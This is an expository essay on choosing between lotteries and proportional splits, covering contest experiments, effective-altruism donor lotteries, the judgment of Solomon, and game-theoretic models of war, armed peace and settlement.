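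This assumes that a party gets no part of w from an equal split. If it regards the split as half a victory, the split is worth 0.5 + w/2 and the party is again indifferent. If it regards the split as most of a victory, perhaps because it can tell its supporters that it won, it prefers the split.

Losing may also be bad in itself, for example because it is humiliating. If losing the toss subtracts d from a party's payoff, the toss is worth 0.5 + (w − d)/2. A party therefore prefers the split if d is greater than w, which is true for any positive d if the party gets no pleasure from winning.

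Parties that compare themselves with their rivals don't necessarily value victory in this way. If a party with a share x cares about its margin over its rival, x − (1 − x), its value is still linear in x, so it remains indifferent between the lottery and the split. A party that values victory gets all of w when its share reaches a certain point and none of it before then, so its value is not linear.

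The position of the step also matters. The table gives the total value of four options to parties that value their own shares linearly and also care about something else. The extra weight is 0.2 in each case.

| What else the party cares about | Coin toss | Equal split | 60 percent chance of everything | Sure 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The margin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
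| Having everything | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Being ahead, with a draw counting half | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Not being left with nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

A party that wants to be ahead is indifferent between an equal split and a 50 percent chance of everything, like a party that cares about the margin. But it greatly prefers a certain 60 percent to a 60 percent chance of everything, since 60 percent already puts it ahead. A rival with the same values would rather take a 40 percent chance of everything than a certain 40 percent, which would leave it behind.

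### Joy of winning and dread of losing

We can't tell from contest spending which of these parties people resemble. In a lottery contest, a higher bid raises the chance of winning and lowers the chance of losing by the same amount. If winning adds w and losing subtracts d, both as fractions of the prize, the equilibrium bid for two parties is 25(1 + w + d). Someone who loves winning can therefore bid as much as someone who dreads losing. But the first would choose a coin toss over an equal split and the second would choose the split, because that choice depends on w − d.

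The zero-prize test has the same problem, because a person may pay for a worthless victory either to win or to avoid losing. Sheremeta mentions evidence from auctions that people dislike losing, but in 2013 he knew of no study that had examined whether this causes overspending in contests.

Experiments in which people choose whether or how to compete are more informative, though they offer somewhat different choices. *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2010) reports that more people entered when the prize was proportional to performance than when the best performer took it all. The winner-take-all contest was not a lottery, so weaker performers had a good reason to stay out regardless of how they felt about winning. Chowdhury and colleagues describe another entry experiment, by Morgan and co-authors, in which people sorted themselves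 into risky and safe types.

In experiments by Kimbrough and co-authors, which Sheremeta also describes, people could settle a dispute with a fair coin flip instead of a contest. They often did, even when one of them was stronger or the result wasn't binding. This shows that people will accept a lottery for a whole prize when the alternative is a costly contest. In the two-person model, a coin flip for a prize of 100 is worth 50 to each party and the contest is worth 25, so a party with no taste for lotteries would still choose the flip. An equal split would also have avoided the expense of the contest.

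Anyone interpreting a direct choice between a coin toss and an equal split would also have to allow for risk aversion. If a person values resources at their square root, a coin toss for everything is better than a certain half only when w is above about 0.41. Someone who picks the split may therefore still enjoy winning quite a lot.

The sums in these experiments were also small. In the experiment with pairs, the 100-franc prize was worth $2.50, and the students bid with money the experimenters had given them. Sheremeta reports that people bid less in lottery contests if they have to earn their money first. If the pleasure of winning is worth a dollar whatever the prize, w is 0.4 for a $2.50 prize and one in a million for a $1 million prize. But the pleasure may grow with the prize, and rival claimants to a throne may mostly want to be the only ruler.

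## Donor lotteries and goods that lose value when divided

A party that doesn't care about winning may still prefer a lottery for the whole prize, because dividing the prize would waste some of it. A *division loss* is the value lost when several parties hold the resources instead of one. Some charitable donors run lotteries to avoid this loss. Each donor pays into a pot and gets a chance of winning proportional to their payment. The winner recommends which charities should get the whole pot, but keeps none of the money.

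In *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery*, Shulman (2016) proposed running donor lotteries through a donor-advised fund, an account that lets someone donate money now and recommend a charity for it later. He was writing for the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with people's money and time.

*Donor lottery details* (Christiano 2017) sets out the terms of the first donor lottery. Eighteen people paid in a total of $45,650, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. Christiano gave each of them a range of numbers proportional in size to their payment, and a public source of random numbers determined the winner. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had put in $5,050 and had an 11 percent chance, won. He later decided to give $21,000 of the pot to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism so that it could employ someone full time for a year.

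The pots then grew, and the largest in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019) was $500,000. Shulman guaranteed the money in case contributions fell short. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge regular donations to effective charities, took over in 2022, and *The 2022 Giving What We Can donor lottery is now open* (Kuhn, 2022) announced a pot of $2 million. In 2023 the only pot was $100,000 because the previous guarantor had withdrawn, for reasons that *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Freeman, 2023) describes as unrelated to the lottery.

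Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports 16 lotteries since 2018, worth $4.7 million, including those held before the organization took over running them. Giving What We Can held its last draw in January 2025 and then ended the lotteries to concentrate on pledges. In April 2025 it was discussing a handover with the Centre for Effective Altruism and with EA Funds, which makes grants on donors' behalf.

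### One lot of research instead of twenty

In *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open*, Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno (2024) give the example of a donor who pays in $5,000 for a 5 percent chance of directing $100,000. If every dollar does the same amount of good, whoever gives it and however much they give, the lottery does as much good on average as giving the $5,000 directly, because 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000. Even a small fee would then make giving directly better. Christiano originally planned a $100,000 pot with a 1 percent fee, to compensate him for the risk of having to top it up. With that fee, the 5 percent chance would have been worth only $4,950.

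Now suppose that research would help the donor find a charity that does 20 percent more good per dollar, but would take time that the donor values as much as $2,000 of ordinary giving. Let one unit be the good that a dollar does without research. A donor who gives $5,000 alone and does the research achieves a net 5,000 × 1.2 − 2,000 = 4,000 units. Without the research, the same gift achieves 5,000 units, so the donor does better to skip it.

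A lottery winner should do the research, because it raises the value of the winnings from 100,000 to 100,000 × 1.2 − 2,000 = 118,000. A 5 percent chance of 118,000 is worth 5,900, which is 900 more than giving directly. This gain is the 1,000 that better giving adds on average, minus an average research cost of only 100, since the donor does the research only after winning.

The loss from dividing the money is easier to see with twenty such donors who each have $5,000. If they give separately without research, they achieve 100,000 units. If they all do the research, their better giving is worth 120,000 units, but finding the same kind of information twenty times uses up 40,000, which leaves 80,000. If they hold a lottery and only the winner does the research, they achieve 118,000.

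The table shows what the same $5,000 achieves on average in pots of different sizes.

| Pot | Chance of winning | Expected good |
|---|---|---|
| No lottery | – | 5,000 |
| $10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| $20,000 | 25% | 5,500 |
| $100,000 | 5% | 5,900 |
| $500,000 | 1% | 5,980 |
| $2,000,000 | 0.25% | 5,995 |

A $10,000 pot is no better than giving directly, because the research only just pays for itself. A $100,000 pot gives the donor nearly all of the possible benefit. A winner of $2 million might do more research, but judging by the table, very large pots need some other justification.

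One such justification is that some projects have a minimum size, such as Shulman's examples of a new organisation or a new staff position. Telleen-Lawton's $5,050 would have paid for about three months of the Czech job. Shulman also describes a trade between two donors that doesn't need a pot. A is giving $500,000 to a charity that can use almost any amount well, while B has $1,000 and thinks her best option needs at least $100,000. B gives her $1,000 to A's charity, and in return A gives B's project a 1 percent chance of receiving $100,000. On average A's charity neither gains nor loses, so A has no objection if A values donations linearly.

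B could also gamble her $1,000 at a casino, but Shulman points out that the casino and the tax authorities would keep part of it.

### Objections to the lottery

The calculation assumes that the winner's research leads to better giving. Kaufman (2022), in *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries*, agrees that it makes sense to search for longer when there is more money to give. But when he was in a position much like a lottery winner's, he didn't spend much time on the decision and gave to the charities he would probably have chosen anyway. For a donor like that, entering the lottery and giving directly again have the same expected value, and the trouble of entering is a reason to give directly.

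*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* (2025), an anonymous forum post, objects that a lottery chooses its grantmaker at random, while funds choose managers for their ability. The author would be surprised if a random winner could beat a fund manager after 40 hours of research. Beating the manager is more plausible after about 500 hours, but that is a lot of work for a grant of $100,000 to $200,000. At $50 an hour, the research costs $25,000, so a winner with $150,000 would have to do about 17 percent better than the fund to break even.

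The objection is strong because a good fund removes the division loss. Suppose a fund has already done the research and its grants are 20 percent more effective. A donor who sends it $5,000 achieves 6,000 units, more than the 5,900 from entering the lottery and repeating the research. A lottery winner could also give the whole pot to the fund, which would make entering worth 0.05 × 120,000 = 6,000 units on average, again the same as the direct gift.

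But Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* says that choosing a fund is itself difficult. If choosing takes effort worth 300 units, a direct gift to the fund achieves 6,000 − 300 = 5,700 units, while the lottery achieves 0.05 × (120,000 − 300) = 5,985 in expectation. A commenter on the anonymous post similarly argues that if he won ten times the money, he would be happy to make the same donations ten times larger, and he would have only a 10 percent chance of having to choose them. The post's author accepts that winners can defer to a fund but sees no evidence that they do.

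Donors may also worry about who will win. Suppose ten people each put in $10,000. Each has a 90 percent chance of losing control of their own $10,000 and a 10 percent chance of gaining control of the others' $90,000. The expected loss and expected gain are both $9,000, so nobody's favourite causes lose money on average, however badly the other nine would spend it. A commenter on Christiano's post makes the same point. There is an exception if some of the others support causes that the donor thinks harmful, since a large pot may help them do more damage per dollar.

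Diminishing returns are a more serious problem. Suppose the best opportunities run out after $50,000 and each further dollar does half as much good. The winner of $100,000 achieves 60,000 + 30,000 − 2,000 = 88,000 units, and a 5 percent chance of that is worth only 4,400. The donor would do more good by giving directly or by entering a lottery for $50,000, where a 10 percent chance is worth 5,800. Winners can partly avoid the problem by supporting several projects, and Telleen-Lawton's first grant used less than half of his pot.

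A lottery also replaces many people's judgements with one person's. Among twenty donors, someone may know of a promising local project that no fund has noticed, and that person should probably support it directly instead of entering the lottery. The other donors' judgements may add less, since in the example they wouldn't have done any research if they had given separately. Still, donors can learn from each other's choices, and a lottery gives most of them less reason to think about where to give.

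Winners could make up for this by publishing their reasons, but according to the anonymous post they rarely do, and the last published report covered the 2018–19 lottery. *Alternatives to donor lotteries* (Belfield, 2021) lists other ways to decide how to spend a pool, including a vote. Voting would involve more people, but each voter would have to repeat the research or vote without it.

### The judgement of Solomon

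In the Bible, two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half. One of them tells him to give the baby to the other woman instead, and he concludes that the woman who offered to give it up is the mother.

If dividing something destroys a fraction L of its value, an equal split gives each of two parties (1 − L)/2, while a coin toss gives each an expected 1/2. In the donors' case L is about 15 percent, because giving separately achieves 100,000 units instead of 118,000. Cutting the baby in half destroys all the value, so L is 1. A party with linear value that doesn't care about winning for its own sake is indifferent between the toss and the split only if L is zero.

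*Solomonic separation* (Miller, Wagner and Zeckhauser, 2013) treats Solomon's proposal as a way of telling the women apart by how they react to risk, and puts less emphasis on the baby being indivisible. On this reading, Solomon never intended to divide the baby. He knew that the true mother would not accept even a small chance of the cut, and he expected that the false mother wouldn't think to pretend she felt the same.

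The false mother's answer is still odd. If she only wanted the baby, she should have asked for a coin toss, because the cut would give her nothing. Spite could explain her choice. Suppose having the baby is worth a to her and the other woman's having it is worth −b to her. The toss is worth (a − b)/2 and the cut is worth 0, so she prefers the cut if b is greater than a. Spite affects her choice here, unlike in a division without loss, because the cut leaves both women with nothing.

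In the judgment of Solomon, the true mother would rather see the child alive with someone else than dead. Suppose keeping the baby is worth 2 to her, the other woman's keeping it is worth 1.5, and its death is worth 0. A fair coin toss for the baby is then worth 1.75 to her, which is more than giving up her claim (1.5) or having the baby cut in half (0). She gave up her claim because Solomon did not offer a coin toss.

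### Sharing what cannot be cut

Many things are useless when cut in half, but people can still share their use or their value. Separated parents can look after a child in alternate weeks. Two heirs can take turns in a house, or sell it and divide the money. If the house sells for what it is worth to them, there is no division loss, and heirs with linear values are again indifferent between dividing the money and tossing a coin for the house. If selling costs 6 percent of the price, the division loss L is 0.06.

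Heirs do not have to gamble for a house just because it cannot be divided. One can take the house and compensate the other, which can be better than either a lottery or an equal split when they value the house differently. Suppose it is worth $100,000 to one and $80,000 to the other. A coin toss is worth $50,000 to the first and $40,000 to the second. If the first takes the house and pays the second $45,000, they end up with $55,000 and $45,000, so both do better than with the toss.

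These arrangements require trust, or a court that will enforce them. Miller and colleagues invent a second case for Solomon in which trust is missing. A wealthy man has two sons who quarrel. He wants to leave his business to one and his other possessions, which are worth much less, to the other. Nothing about the business prevents the sons from sharing its income, but the father can't rely on either of them to pay the other, so the division loss comes from the lack of a credible promise.

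Solomon asks each son how many minutes he would keep his hand in a jar with a scorpion to inherit the business. One writes 2 and the other 30, and Solomon gives the business to the second without making him do it. He reasons that the son who would risk more expects to enjoy the wealth more. If the business is worth 10 to that son and 6 to his brother, a coin toss would produce 8 on average, while Solomon's method produces 10. The trick works only because neither son sees through it, and it doesn't compensate the loser.

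### The same cost drawn as a curve

One can describe the donor's fixed research cost without mentioning division at all. Let D be the number of dollars the donor controls. The most good the donor can do with them is the larger of

D and 1.2D − 2,000

This line has a slope of 1 up to $10,000 and 1.2 after that. It bends upwards, so the donor's value is convex in dollars, even though the donor values every unit of good equally. At $5,000, the chord from $0 to $100,000 has a height of 5,900 units, while the line has a height of 5,000. The 900-unit difference is the donor's expected gain from the lottery.

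Shulman's test for whether to enter a donor lottery is whether n times the money would do more than n times the good. If it would, for whatever reason, a 1-in-n chance of directing the larger sum is better than the certainty of directing the smaller one.

Convexity can also arise from two activities that each have diminishing returns. In *When should you use lotteries?*, Roy (2020) considers someone who divides a budget of time between research and earning money to donate, where the good done is the product of the two results. If each result grows as the time spent on it to the power 0.7, the product grows as total time to the power 1.4, and a 50 percent chance of twice the time is worth about 32 percent more than the original time for certain. If each result grows as the square root of time, the product is linear in total time and the two options are worth the same. Roy gives the analysis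 only a 50 percent chance of being roughly right, and he thinks that money on its own usually has diminishing returns.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Miller and colleagues imagine Solomon offering farmers a choice between two hectares for certain and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of five hectares and a 20 percent chance of one. The gamble averages 4.2 hectares, so a farmer whose output rises in proportion to land takes it. A farmer who can't farm more than two hectares would farm an average of only 1.8 under the gamble, and so chooses the certain two.

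Convexity and division loss are two descriptions of the same 900 units, so including the research cost in the curve and also subtracting it as a loss from dividing the money would count it twice. The reason for the convexity still affects what the donors should do. If one of them did the research and the others trusted the results, the curve would straighten and they would no longer need a lottery. Sharing research would not straighten the curve for someone who simply thinks that one large brain is worth more than two small ones.

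Some losses from division can't be modeled as a function of one party's own share. In the judgment of Solomon, the true mother has no share of the child whether the other woman keeps it or it dies, but those outcomes are very different to her. The cost of guarding a border also depends on who holds the land on the other side.

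## War, settlement and armed peace

Two states that claim the same territory can divide it or fight for all of it. A war resembles a lottery for the whole territory, except that taking part harms both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asks why rational states would choose such a lottery. Whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand without fighting. Fearon leaves out states that enjoy fighting, and leaders who start wars because soldiers and citizens will suffer the losses.

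In his model, states A and B dispute a territory of size 1. A wins a war with probability p, and the winner takes the whole territory. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, measured in the same units as the territory. These costs are relative to what is at stake, so a war that does little damage still has high costs if the states have little to gain from it.

If value is linear, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives A a share x such that

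p − a < x < p + b

The width of this range is a + b, so some division is better than war for both sides whenever war costs anything.

With even odds and a cost of 0.1 to each side, war is worth 0.4 to each, and both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If war had no cost, this range would shrink to the equal split, which would be worth exactly as much to each state as fighting. The costs therefore make both states prefer the equal split to war. Fearon gives a similar example with money, in which two players can agree on how to share $100 or pay $20 each for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any deal that gives each of them at least $31.

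Fearon assumes that states are risk-neutral or risk-averse, which he says means, "loosely", that they prefer a fifty-fifty split to a fifty-fifty chance at all or nothing. Risk-neutral states prefer the split only once they count the costs of war, but his proof doesn't rely on the loose wording.

### Why states might still fight

The model assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither state likes risk, and that the states can divide what they are fighting over. Two risk-seeking states that value territory at the square of their share, with even odds of winning and war costs of 0.1, would each need 63 percent of the territory to give up the war, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon thinks few leaders like risk this much, because a leader who kept accepting such gambles would eventually lose the state, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. He also doubts that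 many disputes are indivisible, since states can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska.

He finds two other explanations more convincing. One is *private information*, meaning that a state knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that its rival doesn't.

Suppose states A and B both know that each has an even chance of winning a war and that war would cost A 0.1. A makes a final demand, which B must accept or fight. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that war would cost B 0.25 and a one-in-four chance that it would cost B only 0.05. If A demands 55 percent of the territory, B will accept either way. If A demands 75 percent, B will accept only if its costs are high, but A's expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4, or about 0.66. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 25 percent risk of war, because 0.66 is more than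 the 0.55 it could get for certain.

B could announce that its costs are low, but it would say the same if they were high, so A has no reason to believe it. Fearon finds the same problem in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make a warning more believable by mobilising troops, which a bluffing state might not want to risk, but mobilisation can also bring war closer.

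*War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example, A makes the same demand whatever B's costs are, and war follows only if those costs are low. The model explains why A risks war, but A could not have predicted whether war would follow.

Fearon's other main explanation is a *commitment problem*, where both states would prefer some deal to war but at least one would later have a reason to break it. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory that yields 10 a year for ten years, and a war costs each side 10. A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance from next year on. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 to A. If A waits, it can get at most 10 this year. The remaining nine years are worth 90, and B could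 then expect 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 from a war, so B would leave A no more than 28. Peace is worth at most 38 to A, so A attacks.

B would promise A 75 of the 100 to prevent this attack, since war now is worth only 10 to B. But B would have no reason to keep the promise next year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power like this one cause several kinds of war, including preventive wars and wars over land that would make its owner stronger.

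### When both sides expect to win

Suppose the odds are even but each state thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning. If war costs each state 0.1, each believes war is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55. Together they demand at least 110 percent of the territory, so no division can satisfy both, even though both are risk-neutral.

More generally, if A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, no division satisfies both when p + r − 1 is greater than a + b. If each state thought it had a 60 percent chance, each would demand half, and both would be indifferent between war and an equal split. If both estimates were higher than 60 percent, no peaceful division would be acceptable to both.

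By its own estimate, each state is choosing a 65 percent chance of the whole territory over a guaranteed half, and the difference is large enough to make up for the losses from war. Neither is therefore choosing a proportional lottery over the corresponding share. The choice is like accepting Cowen's 51 percent game, except that here at least one player must be wrong about the odds. At the true odds, the two states together give up a fifth of the territory's value by fighting.

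Fearon cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. But rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon asks why they don't share what they know. One reason is that a state can lose its military advantage by revealing it.

His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it also knew more about how its own army had improved. If "almost certainly" meant 95 percent, the two estimates added up to 145 percent, and a deal would have been possible only if the two sides' combined losses from fighting came to at least 45 percent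 of what was at stake. Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan was too weak to fight.

Disagreements like this are less plausible once a war has gone on for years. Powell points out that many wars continue even after the fighters have learned a great deal about each other's abilities and determination. He cites a count from Fearon's later work in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 at least ten. These long wars don't show which other explanation is right, but they suggest looking for one that works even when both sides know the odds.

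### The price of staying armed

In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), the economists Garfinkel and Skaperdas offer such an explanation. Two sides that settle can share what is available today, but they give up the chance of a permanent advantage, because winning a war can make a side stronger in later periods too.

The winner of a war may no longer need to arm against the loser. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, build a model around this saving. They suppose that two sides can agree to share income in each period but can't rely on each other to disarm. A settlement is therefore an armed peace, in which both must keep spending on arms. If they fight, the loser never recovers, and the winner takes all future income and no longer needs arms.

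Suppose two sides compete for an income of 100 in every period, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Arms cost each side 10 a period, and a war destroys 40 of the first period's income. The *discount factor* δ is the present value of a unit of income in the next period. It can also represent the probability that there will be another period.

If the sides settle, each gets half the income and pays for its arms, which leaves 40 a period. Peace is therefore worth

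40/(1 − δ)

If they fight, each expects half of the remaining 60 in the first period and pays 10 for arms. In every later period, it has a 50 percent chance of receiving 100, with no need for arms. War is therefore worth

20 + 50δ/(1 − δ)

War is worth more when δ is greater than 2/3.

| Discount factor | Armed peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 70 |
| 2/3 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 220 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 470 |

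In the first period, war is worth 20 and peace is worth 40. In each later period, war is worth 50 and peace is still worth 40. The more weight a side gives to later periods, the better war looks compared with peace. Both sides are risk-neutral, so this effect doesn't come from a liking for risk.

At a discount factor of 0.8, peace is worth 400 to the two sides together and war is worth 440, so any division of the income leaves at least one side worse off than fighting would. In the preventive war example, by contrast, peace was better for the two sides together, but B couldn't be trusted to share the benefit.

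In general, if a war destroys L once and armed peace costs the two sides K per period in total, they prefer war when δ is above

L/(L + K)

The result therefore depends on how much arms spending victory saves. If the winner still had to spend 10 a period on arms, perhaps because of other enemies, war would save only 10 a period, and the threshold would rise from 2/3 to 0.8.

Real armies also tend to cost less than those in the example. McBride and Skaperdas report that countries spent an average of about 2.5 percent of their national income on their armed forces in 2007. If a period is a year, and arms cost the two sides a total of 2.5 out of an income of 100, a war that destroys 40 is worth fighting only if δ is above about 0.94. If the war destroys 200, or two years' income, the threshold rises to about 0.99, so a state with a discount factor of 0.95 would fight only the first war.

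States that expect a long future may also buy more arms. McBride and Skaperdas consider a version in which each side chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning depends on its share of the total, as in the contests described earlier. A higher discount factor makes victory more valuable, so both sides spend more and peace becomes more expensive. If chances are directly proportional to spending, the threshold in the example falls from 2/3 to about 0.39, and at that threshold each side spends about 31 per period.

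### Testing whether a longer future causes conflict

McBride and Skaperdas tested the model with 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two students competed for 100 points in each round, and each lost 30 to arming. They could "split", which gave each half the points for as long as the match lasted, or "flip". If either flipped, the computer picked a winner at random. The conflict destroyed 30 points in the first round, and the winner then received all 100 points in every later round without having to arm.

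Each pair made this choice only once, at the start of the match. After each round there was a 0, 50 or 75 percent chance of another, and the students knew which. By the formula, risk-neutral students should split when this chance is below one third and flip when it is above.

| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points if either flips | Students who chose to flip | Pairs that settled |
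|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50 percent | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75 percent | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Students chose conflict far more often when there could be another round, as the model predicts. But they were hardly more likely to choose it when the chance of another round was 75 percent than when it was 50 percent, although the expected gain from conflict rose from 15 points to 75. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students disliked risk or unequal payoffs. The incentive was also weaker than it looks, because a student's choice made no difference if the other student had already chosen conflict.

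Over a quarter of the choices in single-round matches were flips, even though flipping lowered each player's expected score by 15 points. The students who flipped may have liked gambling or winning, or they may have misunderstood the game, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It shows that many people will choose a lottery when holding a share takes enough resources, but not that they are risk-neutral.

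In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues object that the model treats a war as equally destructive no matter how heavily armed the two sides are. They ran a similar experiment with 108 students at George Mason University, who chose how many units of arms to buy before deciding whether to fight. A student's share of the arms determined both their share of 100 points in a settlement and their chance of winning a conflict.

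In one version, conflict destroyed 10 points per round, regardless of how many arms the students had bought. In another, it destroyed 10 points per round for each unit of arms. Matches lasted four rounds on average, and a unit of arms cost 10 points per round. Students who fought paid for their arms only once, so conflict saved them 30 points per unit over an average match. With fixed damage, conflict destroyed 40 points over the match, so it was worthwhile if the pair owned at least two units. In the other version, it destroyed 40 points per unit, so peace was always better.

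Students chose conflict 72.4 percent of the time when damage was fixed and 37.5 percent of the time when it increased with arms. The size of this difference is hard to interpret because many students may simply have reacted to the much greater damage in the second version. Students in that version bought an average of about three units of arms each, so a conflict between typical students destroyed about 60 points per round, compared with 10 in the first version. Still, the result supports the basic comparison in McBride and Skaperdas's model, in which people weigh what they would lose by fighting against what they would lose by staying armed.

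When arms cost 30 points a unit instead of 10, students bought fewer of them, but conflict became more common in the version where damage depended on arms. They chose it 55 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent when arms were cheap. Each unit now made conflict save 90 points, which was more than the 40 it destroyed. (This part of the experiment also made risky choices safer, because Smith and colleagues rounded negative earnings for a match up to zero.)

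A longer future can also reduce conflict. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (2014), Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden report that repeated interaction considerably reduced the effort players put into taking each other's resources. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of early conflict. To reach peace, players had to make themselves vulnerable and give up the chance to take from opponents they had beaten. They could build trust because they kept meeting. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, the loser disappears, so nobody is left to reward restraint or punish an attack.

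### Comparing the two losses

Suppose a party with linear value has a chance p of winning everything at stake, which is worth V to it. A proportional split gives it a share p. If it expects to lose D in total from dividing and G in total from the gamble, the split is worth pV − D and the lottery is worth pV − G. The party prefers the lottery exactly when D is greater than G, and it is indifferent when they are equal.

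In Fearon's example, D is zero and G is 0.1, so the party prefers the split. In the armed peace example, D is 10/(1 − δ), the cost of arming forever. G is 30, an expected 20 from destruction plus 10 for arms in the first period. D is greater than G when δ is above 2/3, as before.

A party's loss from dividing can include value that goes to its rival. In the preventive war example, a share proportional to A's chance of winning would be 80 of the 100, but A expects no more than 38 if it waits. A therefore loses at least 42 by dividing and only 10 by fighting. Most or all of the 42 goes to B instead of disappearing, so it isn't a division loss in that sense, but it matters just as much to A.

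The rule also assumes fair odds. If the party's guaranteed share is s instead of p, it prefers the lottery when

(p − s)V + D > G

Two states that each expect to win with probability 0.65 meet this condition when the alternative is an equal split, because 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, which is greater than 0.1. They would fight even though they could divide the territory without loss.

Even if one party prefers war to an equal split, the two can sometimes avoid war by agreeing on a different division. Suppose the territory is worth 1 to each party and the odds are even. A would lose 0.1 by holding a share and 0.05 by fighting, so it prefers war to an equal split. B would lose nothing by dividing and 0.2 by fighting, so it could offer A 60 percent of the territory. A would then get 0.5 after its losses, compared with 0.45 from war, and B would get 0.4, compared with 0.3. If the parties agree on the odds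 and can enforce any division, an acceptable one exists unless their combined loss from dividing is greater than their combined loss from war.

### A draw without bloodshed

Two states that would rather fight than maintain an armed peace might do better to toss a coin weighted to match their odds in a war. The toss would destroy nothing, so both sides should prefer it to war whatever their attitude to risk. Powell makes the more general point that, because fighting is destructive, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer to war, even if they like risk or can't divide what they want. But it is difficult to get them to keep such an agreement.

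In the earlier example, at a discount factor of 0.9, armed peace is worth 400 to each side and war is worth 470. A coin toss is worth 500, more than either, if the loser hands over everything and neither side needs arms afterwards. An equal split is also worth 500 if both sides disarm and keep to it.

The loser of the coin toss has a reason to break the agreement. Accepting the result leaves it with nothing, while a war at even odds would be worth 470. A state with a secure half of the income would lose 30 on average by starting the same war. The loser of the toss also keeps its ability to fight, which defeat in a war might have destroyed. If the winner has to keep an army in case the loser changes its mind, the toss no longer saves the cost of arms.

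The two sides could disarm before tossing the coin and have an outside power make sure the loser hands over everything. But if they can disarm reliably, they can also divide the income and stay disarmed. The coin toss has an advantage only if a single handover is easier to enforce than a lasting division.

That might be true if both sides could rearm in secret. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state that caught its disarmed rival by surprise and was certain to win would expect 950, even if the war were as destructive as before. Keeping the agreement gives it only 500. The temptation returns in every period, so inspectors would have to stay for as long as the division lasted. After a coin toss, they might be able to leave once the loser had handed over its income and could no longer afford an army.

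Suppose supervising the handover after a toss costs 30 and inspecting a division costs 4 per period. At a discount factor of 0.9, inspecting the division forever costs 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, so the toss is cheaper. At 0.8, inspections cost 20, so the division is cheaper. If the loser of the toss could rebuild its army later, inspectors would have to watch it too, and the toss would lose most of its advantage.

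Smaller lotteries can be easier to enforce because the loser still has something to protect. Suppose the two sides stay disarmed and toss a coin each period to divide that period's income of 100. The loser can expect an average of 50 a period from future tosses, the same as it would expect from fighting a war at even odds for all later income. War would also give it an expected 20 in the current period, so it has no reason to fight if the loser of each toss keeps at least 20. The winner can therefore take up to 80. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts between families, so a family that lost one draw could hope to win the next.

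A coin toss also doesn't help two states that are both too confident. If each thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning a war that costs it 0.1, it will want at least a 55 percent chance of winning a lottery. Both may understand that a lottery would be bloodless and still reject a fair coin, for the same reason they reject an equal split.

Courts can enforce a decision without either side conquering the other. McBride and Skaperdas argue that independent courts and other institutions could make long-term agreements about arms possible, although such institutions are expensive and take time to build. People who care more about the future, and so have a higher discount factor, have more reason to pay for them. A higher discount factor can therefore encourage war where these institutions are missing, but it can also encourage investment in the institutions that would make war unnecessary.

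*Why Go to Court* (McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai, 2014) uses a similar framework to argue that going to trial can be rational even when both sides have complete information and know that the trial will be risky and costly. For example, two neighbours might share a disputed field but together pay 1,000 a year to protect their claims. If a trial costs 5,000 in total and settles ownership for good, it saves them money after five years, ignoring discounting. But if the court can also enforce a permanent boundary at no further cost, they can divide the field and avoid paying for the trial.
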